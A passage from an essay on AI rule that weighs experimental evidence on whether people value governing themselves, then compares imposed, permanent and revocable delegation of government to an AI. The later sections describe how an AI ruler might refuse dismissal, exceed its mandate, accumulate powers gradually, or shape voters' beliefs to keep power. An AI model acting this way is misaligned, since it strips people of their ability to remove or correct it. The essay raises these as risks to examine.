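If people rejected good rulers because they wanted to govern themselves, they would have the same reason to reject a good AI ruler. The historical cases do not establish that this was their reason, mainly because people who won self-government usually expected better results as well. Researchers can try to separate the two motives in a laboratory by holding the results fixed.

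*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people would pay to keep the right to make a decision. Each participant was paired with a partner. Whoever held the right chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more money but made success more likely. The participant started with the right and stated the minimum effort her partner would have to make for her to give it up. At exactly that effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

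Each choice amounted to a lottery, with known chances of known payments to her and her partner. Later in the session, the researchers presented the same lotteries with no decision attached and asked how much certain money each was worth to her. If she had cared only about the payments, the two lotteries would have been worth the same to her. On average, participants valued the lottery they would get by giving up the decision about 17 percent more than the one they would get by keeping it. At that average, someone who controlled a gamble worth $10 to her would give up control only for a gamble worth about $11.70.

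This experiment is cleaner evidence for authorship than anything in the historical record. Distrust and competence can hardly explain the result, because participants knew the chances and payments in both lotteries. Equal status might explain it, since the alternative was to let a partner decide, and some participants may have disliked being under another person's control. Replacing the partner with a machine would help to test this. Also, if people were willing to give up only 17 percent of what they stood to gain in order to decide for themselves, an AI that doubled their gains would be worth accepting.

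*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) studied whether people behave differently under a rule they have chosen. In groups of four, 276 Brown University students played a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Players each earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10, so each player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did.

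After ten rounds, the students voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine, defecting against a cooperator no longer earned more points than cooperating with one. A computer then chose at random whether to count each group's votes. If it did not count them, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. All the students learned whether they faced the fine and whether their votes had decided this.

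Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more cooperative people, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had voted the same way. The figures below are for the first round after the vote.

| Share who cooperated | Voted for the fine | Voted against the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose the fine | 82% | 41% |
| Computer imposed the fine | 58% | 42% |
| Group rejected the fine | 24% | 15% |

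Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when their group had chosen it, while opponents initially cooperated about equally often either way. Overall, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine had a 40 percent larger effect on cooperation when the students chose it democratically.

Students might have been more willing to follow the rule because it was their own, but they might also have expected more cooperation from one another. Even with the fine, cooperating paid only if the partner was at least 94 percent likely to cooperate too, so a small gain in confidence could matter a great deal. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the effect did not come from what the result revealed about others' votes. A democratic choice could still have made cooperation seem the obvious next step.

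A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, partly supports this second reading. It confirms the effect in the 2010 data but finds none in an experiment where people's pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. If people tried harder under a rule simply because they had chosen it, the effect should have appeared there too. They could still have valued the choice without working harder, so neither experiment measures how much people want to govern themselves.

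The results also give supporters of AI rule some encouragement, because a good rule imposed from outside led to more cooperation than self-government that rejected the rule. Nearly half of the students voted against the fine, and both its supporters and its opponents cooperated far more when the computer imposed it than when their group had voted it down.

The students earned about $25 each for little more than half an hour, and their decisions had no effect after the session ended. We can't infer from such small stakes what people would do if an AI offered to cure their children or prevent a war. Someone might pay a dollar or two for the pleasure of being in charge, but give up control immediately to save a life. Someone else might happily let a stranger choose an investment for her, but never her daughter's school. Half an hour is also too short for anyone to come to resent a ruler or get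 used to one.

We also can't easily generalize from one person's control of a gamble to a citizen's share in a national decision. The surveys that put a price on elections did concern national government, but a survey about rule by AI would have the same weakness unless it told respondents to assume that the AI was benevolent and competent, and they believed it.

People could also lose their share in government while gaining more control over their own lives. Bales calls the loss of people's ability to build a good life "incapacitation", and humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization "disenfranchisement". A benevolent AI might make it easier for everyone to study, travel or start a business while leaving them no say in what their society became. In one of Bales's scenarios, people run a flourishing civilization on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy,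 and he leaves open whether this would be bad.

Someone who wanted only to direct her own life could be content in that world. UPIAS's demands about institutions and patients' insistence on hearing their diagnoses are evidence that people want to direct their own lives. The evidence that they also want to help write their nation's laws is weaker.

### Imposed, permanent and revocable rule

How an AI came to rule could matter as much as how well it ruled. A government or company might impose it on people. Voters might choose it permanently, binding their descendants as well as themselves. Or they might only give it power that they could later take back.

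Colonized peoples and married women rejected imposed rule, and an AI that imposed its rule on people for their own good would be paternalistic however well it governed. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI systems meant to help people flourish. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them live up to their own goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. They want users and communities to keep the choice, but the two can disagree, and guidance that a community has chosen may be an imposition on the people it outvoted.

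Permanent rule by an AI, if chosen by a vote, would at least begin with the agreement of the majority. Its defenders could compare the vote to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, because a frightened public might dismiss a good AI just when it was most needed. But Odysseus was tied up for one voyage, while permanent rule would leave people born later under a ruler they had never chosen and could not remove. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a man should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all further use of it. People who voted for permanent rule would be giving up the freedom of others as well as their own.

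Making the AI's rule permanent would also be an odd choice for people who took reflection seriously, because they would be treating their present opinion of the AI as final when they could expect to learn more about it. Permanence makes sense only if the AI could not govern well without it, or if dismissing a good ruler is a greater danger than being unable to remove a bad one.

Revocable delegation answers more of the objections. People who distrusted the AI could dismiss it, and those who valued authorship could see its decisions as an exercise of their own authority, as a team can with the decisions of a coach it has hired. But people would have to be able to dismiss the AI in practice, and Rost gives several reasons to doubt that they could.

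A sufficiently capable AI could refuse to give up power. The Roman Republic sometimes gave a dictator emergency powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, won his war within sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that this system relied on other Romans being able to watch a dictator and punish him if he stayed. The threat of punishment would do less to deter a superintelligent AI. It might accept dismissal because it had the right values, or because engineers had made resistance impossible, but nobody has yet shown how to guarantee either. Rost also raises the possibility that an AI would conclude on its own that good government depends on keeping people's trust.

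People could also give away their power gradually. If an AI managed one area well, legislators would have good reason to hand it another, and each transfer could be democratic even if together the transfers left legislators with little to decide. In a pandemic or financial crisis, the AI might exceed its mandate and handle the crisis well, and legislators would probably approve afterwards.

A mere right to object would not prevent this. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a European Union procedure to challenge a proposed law on collective action by workers. The European Commission had to review the proposal but was free to keep it. The Commission did not accept the parliaments' objections, but it withdrew the proposal, saying that national governments did not support it enough. To control an AI, legislators would need a veto they could use even when the AI disagreed.

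People who delegated government to an AI would also need to be able to manage without it if they took power back. Island territories can hesitate to leave a country that funds their public services, and a country that only an AI knew how to run would be even more dependent. Mill's worry that such rule makes people passive would then be a practical problem, because people who last ran a hospital system thirty years ago cannot take one over in a week. To keep the delegation revocable, the country would have to pay people to practice work that the AI could do better.

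The AI could also influence the decision to keep it in power. Bales points out that a system might gain power by shaping what people want and believe. If it controlled most of what voters heard about its performance, a large majority voting to renew its mandate would be no better evidence of consent than an election victory for an autocrat who controlled the press.

Bentham's Bulldog's point about speed creates another difficulty, because people cannot approve each decision in advance if good government requires decisions faster than they can make them. This need not matter for most decisions, since voters can let an AI set interest rates or redirect trains and reverse the policy later if they dislike it. But they cannot reverse a nuclear strike, the release of a self-spreading organism or the creation of a new population of AI systems with rights of their own. In those cases, people would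 have to decide beforehand what the AI may do without asking them.
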